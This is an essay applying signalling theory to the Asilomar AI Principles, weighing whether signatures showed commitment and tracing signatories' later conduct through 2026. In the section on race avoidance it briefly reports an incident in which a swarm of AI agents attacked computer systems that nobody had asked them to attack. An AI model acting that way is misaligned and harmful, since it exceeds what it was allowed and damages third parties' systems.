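Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled what economists now call cheap talk. A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The message affects them only through that action, and the sender may distort the truth. They proved that the sender will divide the possible facts into ranges and, in effect, report only the range. They also showed that, in a certain sense, messages are more informative when the two parties want more similar things.

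Suppose a minister has to set the share of an AI budget that goes to safety research. A scientist knows the right share, but the minister considers every share equally likely. The minister wants the right figure, while the scientist, whose field would get the money, wants ten percentage points more. The scientist would always inflate exact figures and the minister would learn to discount them, but two vague messages can stay believable. If "a little" means less than 30% and "a lot" means more, the minister does best to choose the middle of the range the scientist indicates, 15% or 65%. A scientist who knows that the right figure is 30% would like 40%, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by exaggerating. If the scientist wanted 25 points more instead of ten, even the vague messages would not be believable, and the minister should ignore them.

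A signature carries very little detail, since a person either signs or doesn't, and signing requires nothing else of them. How much it conveys depends on the audience. Safety researchers looking for collaborators and people who share their concerns want to find each other, so a signature can be informative between them. Someone who sells AI products wants the public to think they are responsible whether or not they are, so their signature should tell the public almost nothing.

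### Expensive acts

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can tell more productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. In the main example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to an employer and each worker in the other is worth 2. Education doesn't raise anyone's productivity, but a unit of it costs a worker in the first group 1 and a worker in the second half as much, counting effort as well as money.

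Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would spend 1.5 on that education and keep only 0.5, and so prefers the lower wage. A more productive worker spends 0.75 on the same education and keeps 1.25, and so buys it. The employer's guess about each worker is then correct. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the groups.

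Education is informative only if it is harder for one group to get than for the other. If it were equally easy for both, everyone would get it and the employer would learn nothing. A pledge can therefore be expensive and still uninformative. FLI could have charged $1,000 per signature, but this would have sorted people mainly by wealth. It would have learned more by requiring teams to publish the results of their safety tests, which is easy for a team that already tests thoroughly and damaging for one that has something to hide.

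Signing the Principles carried some cost in Spence's sense, which includes time and psychic costs. In January 2017, a researcher might have felt foolish endorsing a text about superintelligence. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied cases of this kind, in which some misreporting is costly, and found that the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk as the cost becomes small. The embarrassment probably faded fast, because anyone who signed after the first day joined more than 800 others. The earliest signatures are therefore somewhat better evidence than the later ones, though mostly of a willingness to discuss long-term risks in public.

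A signature that is easy to give can still be credible if the signer has a reputation to lose. Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliability, but more prominent people have one to protect. If the head of a laboratory signs a pledge and breaks it, people may not believe the next one. But they must first recognise the breach, and the loose wording of the Principles makes this difficult, so famous signatories risked less than their fame suggests.

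### How far a signature should change an estimate

Suppose that 30% of a field of 1,000 people are committed and that 90% of the committed sign. The table shows the size of the effect by comparing a pledge that requires nothing of its signatories, which 60% of the rest also sign, with a demanding one, which only 10% of the rest sign.

| | Free pledge | Costly pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Committed people who sign | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
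| Others who sign | 420 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
| Total signatories | 690 | 340 |
| Probability that a signatory is committed | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Probability that a non-signatory is committed | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The probability that a signatory is committed is the number of committed signatories divided by all signatories, which is 270/690 (0.39) for the free pledge and 270/340 (0.79) for the costly one. An observer who had seen neither list would have put the probability at 0.30, so the free signature raises it by nine percentage points and the costly one by 49. If uncommitted people had signed the free pledge at the same rate as committed people, the probability would have stayed at 0.30.

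The less informative list is also twice as long. A signature could remain good evidence of commitment even if greater demands on signatories deterred many committed people. If half of the committed people and only 5% of the rest signed, the list would have 185 names, each with a 0.81 probability of belonging to a committed person. The number of signatures on FLI's list, 5,720, is therefore weak evidence of commitment on its own.

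In the free case, not signing is more informative than signing, since it lowers the estimate from 0.30 to 0.10. That inference works only if everyone considered the pledge and committed people had no reason to refuse it. Many AI researchers probably never opened FLI's form, and Bill Hibbard declined because he wanted a stronger text, so it would be unfair to hold a missing name against anyone.

Nobody knows the rates at which committed and uncommitted people signed the Principles. But a web form that asks only for a name and an email address does nothing to deter uncommitted people, so the column for free signatures is the more natural comparison.

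### Critics of voluntary principles

In a 2018 paper for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch and colleagues doubted that researchers could control AI through voluntary agreements among themselves. They wanted states to be able to punish violations and to keep products that had not passed a safety assessment off the market. They complained that the Principles use many legal terms without saying what they mean, which leaves open who has the right to define them. They also pointed out that Principle 5 warns against cutting corners on safety standards, although no such standards existed yet.

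Their argument about employers is the most relevant to signatures. Principles 4 and 5 call for trust and cooperation between developers, but most institutions reward cooperation only when it serves their own aims. If it conflicts with profit or national security, a researcher who follows the Principles may lose a job or status, or even go to prison. Signing demands little of anyone, and the risk comes later, after the signatory has received credit for it. An engineer could sign sincerely in 2017 and give in to a manager several years later.

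Bartosch and colleagues also objected that the Principles set no absolute limits, or "red lines". They cited Principle 19 but seem to have misread it. The principle warns against assuming that AI cannot become very capable, which is a reason for caution, not permission to build it. They had a better case with Principle 22, which allows work on self-improving systems under strict controls and does not consider a ban. Their best point was that FLI required 90% support before it adopted a principle, whereas a precautionary approach would require 90% support before anyone developed a dangerous technology.

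Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, whose ethical principles many AI codes resemble. Mittelstadt argued that four things make such principles effective in medicine and that AI development lacks all of them:

- Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a formal duty to the patient. Developers in private companies have their main duty to shareholders.
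- Medicine has a long professional history, and has revised its norms after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings.
- Hospitals and professional bodies have tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics review committees. Methods for doing this in software have mostly stayed in universities.
- A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. The main professional bodies in computing can only expel a member, who may carry on writing software.

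Mittelstadt wrote that without enforceable obligations, signing up to a code "costs developers nothing" but can immediately improve their reputation. He cites a meta-analysis of research on other codes, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations had absorbed them into their culture and actively enforced them. The Asilomar signatories belonged to hundreds of organisations, but an employee's signature did not commit the organisation listed beside it to enforce anything.

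The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because medicine acquired these supports gradually. The American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and was paternalistic towards patients. Mittelstadt accepts that AI principles would count as a success if they led to regulation with clear duties towards users, but warns that they may instead give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

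### What a free statement can still do

A defender of the Principles could accept all this and still argue that the list was useful, even if each signature revealed little about the signatory. The list could plausibly have been useful in four ways, only some of which require the signatories to have been sincere.

A public list can create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The postdoc and the professor in the story told at Asilomar, who each studied AI safety in secret, lacked this knowledge. But FLI's list makes it common knowledge only that certain people signed. Colleagues can correctly conclude that the concern is widespread only if a fair number of the signatures are sincere.

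A signature can also make it socially easier to raise a concern, even if the signer was insincere. A doctoral student who wants to work on catastrophic risk can point to Principle 21 and to their supervisor's name below it. A supervisor who signed only because everyone else was signing will still find it awkward to call the subject ridiculous.

Coordination is more demanding. Suppose two teams can each test their systems carefully or hurry. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both hurry, and a careful team gets 0 if its rival hurries. If the hurrying rival gets 2, each team does best to be careful when the other is, so teams that promise care have a reason to keep their word. If the rival gets 4, each team does best to hurry whatever the other does, and would promise care only to slow the other down. Some doubt remains even in the first case, because a team that has decided to hurry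 gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival is careful, and so still gains if its promise persuades the rival to be careful. Principle 5 can therefore help sincere teams that fear their rivals will hurry, but not teams that would race anyway.

Finally, critics can quote the text against the people who signed it, and insincere signatories are, if anything, better targets. California's AJR 6 did something similar in 2023, quoting Principle 20 and complaining that nobody was following it. Vague wording limits this use too, because the accused can usually offer another interpretation.

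Bartosch and colleagues criticized the Principles but also called them "an excellent starting point" for discussion. They credited the Principles with two early effects: the University of Montreal's process for drafting its own AI principles, and a call by some 60 scientists to boycott KAIST, a South Korean research university, over its cooperation with an arms manufacturer. They gave no evidence that the Principles were necessary for either.

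### The chemical industry's pledge

Other industries have tried voluntary pledges for longer, and in one case researchers could measure the results. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. The industry's reputation was very poor at the time, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people.

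Responsible Care was much more detailed than the Asilomar text. It had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, and the association required every member to adopt them. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no outside check required. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

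King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that US factories must file with the government. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry, so that large plants were not rated worse just for being large.

Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known ones. Members improved no faster than other firms. In some models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, and the models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement. King and Lenox were rightly cautious about concluding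 that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped members cut emissions.

Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly 50% over the period. Only the comparison with non-members shows why the association would have been wrong to present this as a success for its pledge.

The programme later changed. Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as replying to the study that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak later found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic chemicals. This fits King and Lenox's original suggestion that self-regulation needs sanctions from informed outsiders, though companies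 may also have improved for other reasons.

Responsible Care also seems to have helped its members' reputations. The Tuck article reports that the program raised chemical firms' share prices by reducing public concern, and Barnett and King found signs that it reduced spillovers from participants to the wider industry. A pledge can evidently benefit an industry without making its signatories cleaner than their competitors.

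### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a pledge much closer in subject to the Principles. Sixteen companies had accepted eight commitments on AI safety, security and public trust. Seven companies signed up in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers scored every company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

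The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them, but none met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Their average score is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its main text. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks in the table of scores but is listed in the introduction among the companies that scored zero. Both averages are low, but Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public.

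Other scores are too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but several companies got full scores because they made no such models. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two charities, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The 53% average is best understood as a rough measure of what companies chose to document.

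Companies made these commitments in their own names, to a government, and in language specific enough to score, all advantages that the Principles lacked. Even so, Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised, and they criticised the White House for creating no way to monitor the rest.

### Attracting signatories and changing them

Neither the scores nor the signatures show what the companies would have done without the pledge. A pledge may change its signatories' behavior, or it may attract those who would have complied anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 companies already test their models thoroughly, and a pledge attracts 30 of those and 10 of the others. If the pledge changes nothing, 75% of the signatories and 17% of the other companies test thoroughly, a gap of 58 percentage points.

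Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring ended, so the researchers suspected that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. They did not score companies that had not signed or compare the signatories' conduct before and after signing.

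The Seoul commitments of May 2024 show a similar pattern. Nine of the 16 companies that had signed the White House text by the end of July 2024 also signed in Seoul. On Wang and colleagues' indicators, those nine average about 64% and the other seven about 39%. The scores include conduct up to seven months after Seoul, so the second pledge could explain a little of the gap. More probably, the companies with the most advanced models also had the most safety work to report and the strongest reasons to attend. Some of the other seven, such as Adobe, may have had little reason to attend a summit on the most advanced AI.

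In the chemical industry, companies with poor records joined more often, perhaps to deflect criticism. Similarly, some people may have signed the Principles because their employers had a reputation to repair, though others must have signed because they already worked on AI safety. A signature from someone already working on AI safety is good evidence of that person's commitment, even if signing changed nothing. Signatures meant to repair a reputation would make the signatories as a whole look more committed than they are.

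### Tests of later conduct

Better evidence of commitment has to come from what signatories did after January 2017. Signing another open letter is weak evidence because it requires about as little sacrifice as signing the first. Turning down a military contract, delaying a profitable product or publishing an embarrassing test result is more convincing, because someone who did not care about the principle in question would not have accepted the loss.

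The conduct must also bear on a principle specific enough to violate. Hardly anything a signatory does could contradict Principle 19, whereas a decision to compete by skipping safety tests would clearly contradict Principle 5. A signatory deserves no credit for complying with a principle that allows almost any behaviour.

Evidence of whether a signatory followed the Principles should include a record from someone else. FLI collects names but does not ask signatories to report how they have applied the Principles. The available evidence is therefore skewed towards famous signatories, whose decisions journalists follow, and those who describe their own good deeds. For most of the 5,720 signatories, there is no public record of whether they followed the Principles, and this should not be treated as a breach.

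The hardest requirement is a comparison with similar people who did not sign. Suppose the share of signatories who publish on AI safety rose from 10% before 2017 to 25% afterwards. If the share among comparable non-signatories rose from 8% to 20% over the same years, signing can explain at most 3 of the 15 points. Even that difference might exist because the signatories' interest in safety was already growing faster when they signed.

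## What academic signatories did afterwards

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing academics who signed the Asilomar AI Principles with similar academics who did not, so there is no statistical answer to whether signing changed what professors worked on, said or funded. The existing evidence is about individuals, most of them famous, and it is better for ruling out the Principles' influence than for establishing it. For instance, a professor who already ran a safety laboratory in 2016 could not have started it because of the Principles, which were published in 2017.

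### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio is the most informative case because he signed the principles in 2017, later came to fear a catastrophe from AI, and has described when that fear began.

In January 2017, Yoshua Bengio was mostly concerned with economics and misuse. Asked about the highlights of the conference, he chose the economists' talks on the first day, especially Jeffrey Sachs's (Conn, *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, 2017). He told the Future of Life Institute that one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or for personal gain, and that a more equal world would reduce it. His public worry was much the same in January 2019, when he told *Nature* that the "dangers of abuse" were very real (Common Dreams, *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'*, 2019).

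Principles 21 and 22, on existential risk and self-improving systems, cover both the abuse of AI by people who control it and the possibility that nobody controls it. Bengio had endorsed both principles, but by his own account he gave little thought to uncontrolled AI for years afterwards.

The turning point was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio told TIME that his reaction was "visceral", and he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how soon AI might surpass people. By March 2023 he was advising FLI's staff as they wrote the letter calling for a pause in AI training. That August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023), he tried to explain why researchers with similar values disagree so strongly about existential risk. He also wrote there that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore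 the harmful uses of his research, and had not paid enough attention to "the possibility of losing control to superhuman AIs".

He changed his mind nearly six years after signing. People tend to tidy up the story of how they came to believe something, and contact with FLI may have made the later step easier for him. Still, even one of the field's leading researchers could evidently sign all 23 principles without being worried about all 23 subjects.

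Bengio's later conduct is much stronger evidence than his signature that he takes the risk from AI seriously. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported that in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI. He would have had little reason to spend his time that way otherwise. His signature alone would not have been a good basis for predicting this in 2017.

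### Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, the year before the Asilomar conference. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described Dragan as one of the centre's principal investigators. Both had therefore committed part of their careers to the problem in Principle 10, how to make AI systems pursue what people value, before FLI published the Principles. Their signatures accurately reflected their commitment, but anyone who knew their research would have learned almost nothing new from the signatures.

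Russell has since moved towards supporting compulsory rules. In May 2024 he and other scientists published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI. In the accompanying release from the University of Oxford (2024), he complained that there are "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies". Compulsory rules go well beyond the Principles, which are voluntary. His shift seems unlikely to have resulted from signing them, though it may have resulted from seeing what voluntary norms achieved.

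Russell also signed FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports him as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement is one sentence long and uses the word "prohibition", but Russell still felt the need to explain what he took it to mean.

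Dragan's concern in 2017 was that robots would "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do", so people had to specify the right objective. She did not expect robots to revolt. In 2023, while still an associate professor at Berkeley, she signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to make mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By early 2024 she was leading AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

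She kept working on the same subject after changing employers. The move shows persistence, but it was not obviously a sacrifice, since a senior job at a large technology company usually pays better than a professorship. It also gives her more power over the work the Principles cover. Under Principle 5, teams should not cut corners on safety, and a safety lead inside such a team can object to a release in a way that a professor cannot. Outsiders rarely see the internal decisions that would show whether she has done so.

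Russell and Dragan should not count as two independent pieces of evidence either, because they came from the same research centre. That shared affiliation is a better explanation for their signatures than the Principles are for anything they did later.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun was a professor at New York University as well as Facebook's director of AI research when he signed. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, arguing that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate people, because that drive comes from evolution, not intelligence. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

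LeCun has also kept his name off later texts. Someone added it to the pause letter in March 2023, and FLI removed it after he said he had not signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that he was missing from the Statement on AI Risk that May, although Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, headed the list. Company policy is a poor explanation for his absence. The signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include a research scientist at Meta AI, so Meta evidently did not stop all its staff from signing, and LeCun had been making the same argument for years.

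LeCun's dismissal of extinction risk does not breach the Principles as written. Principle 21 requires efforts against risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact", and a person who thinks extinction practically impossible can conclude that very little effort is commensurate. Principle 19 warns against assuming upper limits on what AI will be able to do, but LeCun's argument concerns what machines will want, and he can accept that they will become very capable. Principle 22 requires strict control of self-improving systems, which he could fully support while expecting the controls to be easy.

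Bengio and LeCun both signed the principles in 2017 but held different positions in 2023. Hinton is not among the signatories whom FLI usually names, yet he went public with his fears in the same spring as Bengio. Three people are weak evidence, but among these three, signing in 2017 does not predict who ended up worried.

### Who signed again

If academics signed in 2017 out of a lasting concern about catastrophic risk, many of them should also have signed the later statements on it. Neither FLI nor the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement, has published the overlap between their lists, so this section relies on a small sample.

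The fifteen people FLI interviewed about the Principles are a reasonable choice. The Future of Life Institute selected them in early 2017, when nobody could know what they would sign six years later, so their later behaviour cannot have affected the selection. At least six of them signed the 2023 statement:

- Guruduth Banavar, formerly of IBM
- Yoshua Bengio
- Anca Dragan
- Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement
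- Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell
- Roman Yampolskiy

Eleven of the fifteen worked mainly at universities in 2017, and at least five of those eleven signed again. The count may be low because the Center for AI Safety's page displays its list in instalments, and some of the other nine of the fifteen may appear further down. Their absence from the first instalment does not show that they refused to sign. It would not be surprising if Dan Weld had not signed, since he complained in 2017 that superhuman AI was a distraction, but LeCun is the only prominent academic signatory whose absence is well documented.

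Six out of fifteen is also a very rough estimate. Even if FLI had drawn the names at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. But FLI chose people willing to discuss the Principles at length, who were presumably more interested than the average signatory, so the rate among all academics on the list is probably lower.

Several of the six were already working on the subject. Yampolskiy was a safety researcher and Dragan was at Russell's centre. Selman's Future of Life Institute profile lists the safety and interpretability of deep reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, as his research interests closest to existential safety. Their work had already shown what they expressed by signing a second time. Bengio is the clear exception, because he held quite different beliefs when he signed the second time.

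Signing the 2023 statement is nevertheless clearer evidence of a person's opinion than signing the Principles was. The statement makes a single claim, so nobody could sign it because they supported other parts about privacy or shared prosperity. The Center for AI Safety designed it partly to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Signatories still didn't have to do anything beyond signing. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes verifying signatures by email or personal contact, much like FLI's checks.

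Bengio and Russell also signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, making them the clearest examples of academics who signed all three texts. Its demands are greater than those of the earlier texts, but they fall mostly on people in companies. A professor who signs it is asking other people to stop, while a researcher at a company that hopes to build superintelligence would be asking for a ban on their employer's main project. If university staff turn out to be overrepresented on the 2025 list, their jobs may explain this as much as their beliefs do.

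### Why experts sign open letters

Signatory lists don't show why people signed, and the nearest direct evidence of motives comes from the pause letter of March 2023. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course that spring, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the letter's early signatories. These were the first hundred with public email addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions (a 26% response rate) and spoke personally with 21 people. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

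Almost no respondents had much hope of getting the pause the letter asked for, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it described. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that people weigh up such a document, and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

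The signatories mainly wanted to draw attention. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to slow down, and Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Others were addressing the public or regulators. Alan Winfield, who signed to draw attention to AI's risks, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. All the respondents thought companies were developing AI too fast, so they sincerely supported the letter's general direction, if not its request.

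Vardi's case also shows that a second signature can add little evidence of a person's views. A month after telling the students how much of the pause letter he rejected, he appeared among the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk, as did at least five other people whom Struckman and Kupiec thank by name: Rosman, Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola, Steve Petersen and Alessandro Saffiotti. His positions were consistent, because the statement is much shorter than the letter and does not ask for a pause, but anyone counting names would have taken him for a firm supporter of both.

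These findings may not apply to the 2017 signatories. The pause letter appeared four months after ChatGPT, amid intense press coverage, and drawing attention to an emergency was an obvious reason to sign. The Principles described no emergency and set no deadline. FLI had personally approached hundreds of experts about the pause letter, whereas thousands of people seem to have found the Asilomar form on their own. The students also held most of their conversations in late April and early May 2023, when it was fairly clear that the laboratories were not pausing, and signatories could easily say they had never expected a pause.

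The finding most likely to apply to both texts is that signatories agreed with only part of what they signed. Patrick Lin approved of the general direction of the Principles, and Rosman's reasoning six years later was very similar. The 2017 signatories had even more room for partial disagreement because their text contained 23 statements instead of one demand.

### Principle 2 and research money

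FLI was already funding the research on the beneficial use of AI that Principle 2 calls for before it published the Principles. In 2015 it awarded about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 projects, with recipients including Russell, Selman and Weld. The results were visible at Asilomar. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), Selman says he was most impressed by the progress since the Puerto Rico meeting two years before and by the "serious technical research into AI safety issues" at the workshop.

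A principle published in 2017 cannot have caused any of that. The grants make the signatures slightly harder to interpret, because some academics were endorsing a text from an organisation that had funded them. Weld's open criticism shows that a grant did not guarantee agreement, but grantees had one more reason to sign when asked.

FLI made a second, smaller round of grants in 2018, giving about $2 million to ten projects on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The round came after the Principles but continued a programme that began before them. A 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, explains FLI's later spending much better than Principle 2 does. The gift left FLI with over $600 million.

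In 2023, Bengio and Russell joined Chinese and Western colleagues in asking leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* gives the text of their joint statement.

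The two men's demand for a one-third share suggests that they thought the funding called for in Principle 2 had fallen far short of what was needed. FLI itself funded new safety work by Bengio, a prominent signatory, but only in 2025, when it was among the first funders of his LawZero. That was eight years after he signed and more than two years after ChatGPT changed his mind.

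## What signatories who lead AI companies did afterwards

A few signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles ran an AI company or its research, so they could order changes in conduct that academic signatories could mostly only request. There is good evidence that three of them signed: Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and was running it in 2017; Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023; and Ilya Sutskever, a leader of research at OpenAI until 2024.

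Dario Amodei of Anthropic may not have signed, since the evidence for his signature is a late addition to an encyclopedia article. His conduct is still worth examining because he has written more than the other three about slowing AI down. Sam Altman of OpenAI does not seem to have signed.

Principles 5, 18, 21 and 22 are the most useful to compare with what these signatories did, because they deal with decisions that company leaders face. But leaders only partly determine what their companies do. DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014, and Hassabis could not set Google's policy alone.

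### Race avoidance

Principle 5 calls on teams to cooperate so that none of them cuts corners on safety. A leader who followed it would agree with competitors on the tests a model must pass, hold back a model that had not passed them even if a rival was about to launch, and warn competitors about dangerous failures. Companies could release a model every month without violating the principle, provided they skipped no tests. But careful testing takes time, so a leader's willingness to accept delays is some of the best evidence outsiders can get that the leader is following it.

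In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter asking laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. It quotes Principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with commensurate care and resources, and calls the Principles "widely-endorsed". In the same passage, FLI wrote that such planning "is not happening" and that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race". FLI used the endorsements to give its demand authority while complaining that they had not changed what the laboratories did.

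No leading laboratory announced a pause. A year later the Future of Life Institute (2024) concluded that the developers' "primary commitment is to speed and their own competitive advantage", and that lawmakers would have to impose safety on them. FLI was not a neutral judge of how companies had responded to its own letter, but the companies did keep training models.

Musk signed the pause letter the same month he incorporated xAI. He did not break the letter's terms, because xAI's first model, Grok, was weaker than GPT-4 and came out that November, after the proposed six-month pause would have ended. At xAI's launch, he said that he would pause AI if he could, but that he thought a pause was unrealistic and wanted to build AI well instead. Every competitor can reason the same way, and if they all do, they will create the race that Principle 5 is meant to prevent.

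The laboratories have cooperated a little. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous tendencies and published the results. However, the models were already on sale, so the tests could not have delayed their release.

Competition over releases continued into 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described new models that July from OpenAI, Meta and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. At the US government's request, OpenAI had first limited its model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners so that its capabilities could be assessed. Officials had also told Anthropic earlier to restrict two of its models. These delays served the purpose of Principle 5, but they came from a government rather than from cooperation between teams.

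In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. His proposal for companies is close to a detailed version of Principle 5. He warned that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

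He also defended not having paused in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. This is a reasonable objection to the timing of FLI's letter, but a less convincing reply to Principle 20, which calls for planning in advance.

According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours. Two of the three are confirmed signatories, and the third apparently did not sign. Agreeing required nothing of them, and there is no public sign that Musk's or Hassabis's company postponed a model as a result.

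Trent suspected that the call to slow down "functions like a moat", protecting Anthropic from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company has an obvious interest in a rule that preserves everyone's relative position. The proposal may still be right, but this interest makes it weak evidence that Anthropic was making a sacrifice.

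In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic stays at the frontier, reasoning he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that other companies can copy the safety methods a successful company publishes, and that they have a reason to adopt its responsible practices if those practices attract good researchers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence on the others but also accelerates the whole field.

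The mechanism is plausible, and companies do copy each other's safety policies. But the argument gives a company a reason to keep up whatever its position, since a leader should stay ahead to raise the others' safety standards and a company that falls behind should catch up to regain its influence. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead when its mission required it, but outsiders can check few such decisions.

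Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A voluntary delay would suggest that the company is not determined to win regardless of the consequences, but delays can also have ordinary technical or commercial causes. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the new policy to cost the company much, though a single morning's trading is poor evidence.

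### Lethal autonomous weapons

No company can prevent an arms race alone, so Principle 18 requires almost nothing of an individual leader. A pledge that FLI organised in 2018 is a better test because it covers the signatories' own conduct. In the text reproduced by The Next Web (2018), they promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone who did.

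Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted 2,400 individual signatories from 90 countries, and over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries. Musk signed, and so did DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google DeepMind also signed as an organisation, which no company seems to have done for the Principles. The Future of Life Institute now lists 5,218 signatures on the pledge.

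The promise is firm, but FLI explained that it did not cover the drones of the time, which people controlled, or systems that only defend against other weapons. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, praised the signatories for "shifting from talk to action". Most of them, though, did not have to change anything, because they made no weapons and had no plans to. The value of the promise would depend on what they did when a military customer approached them.

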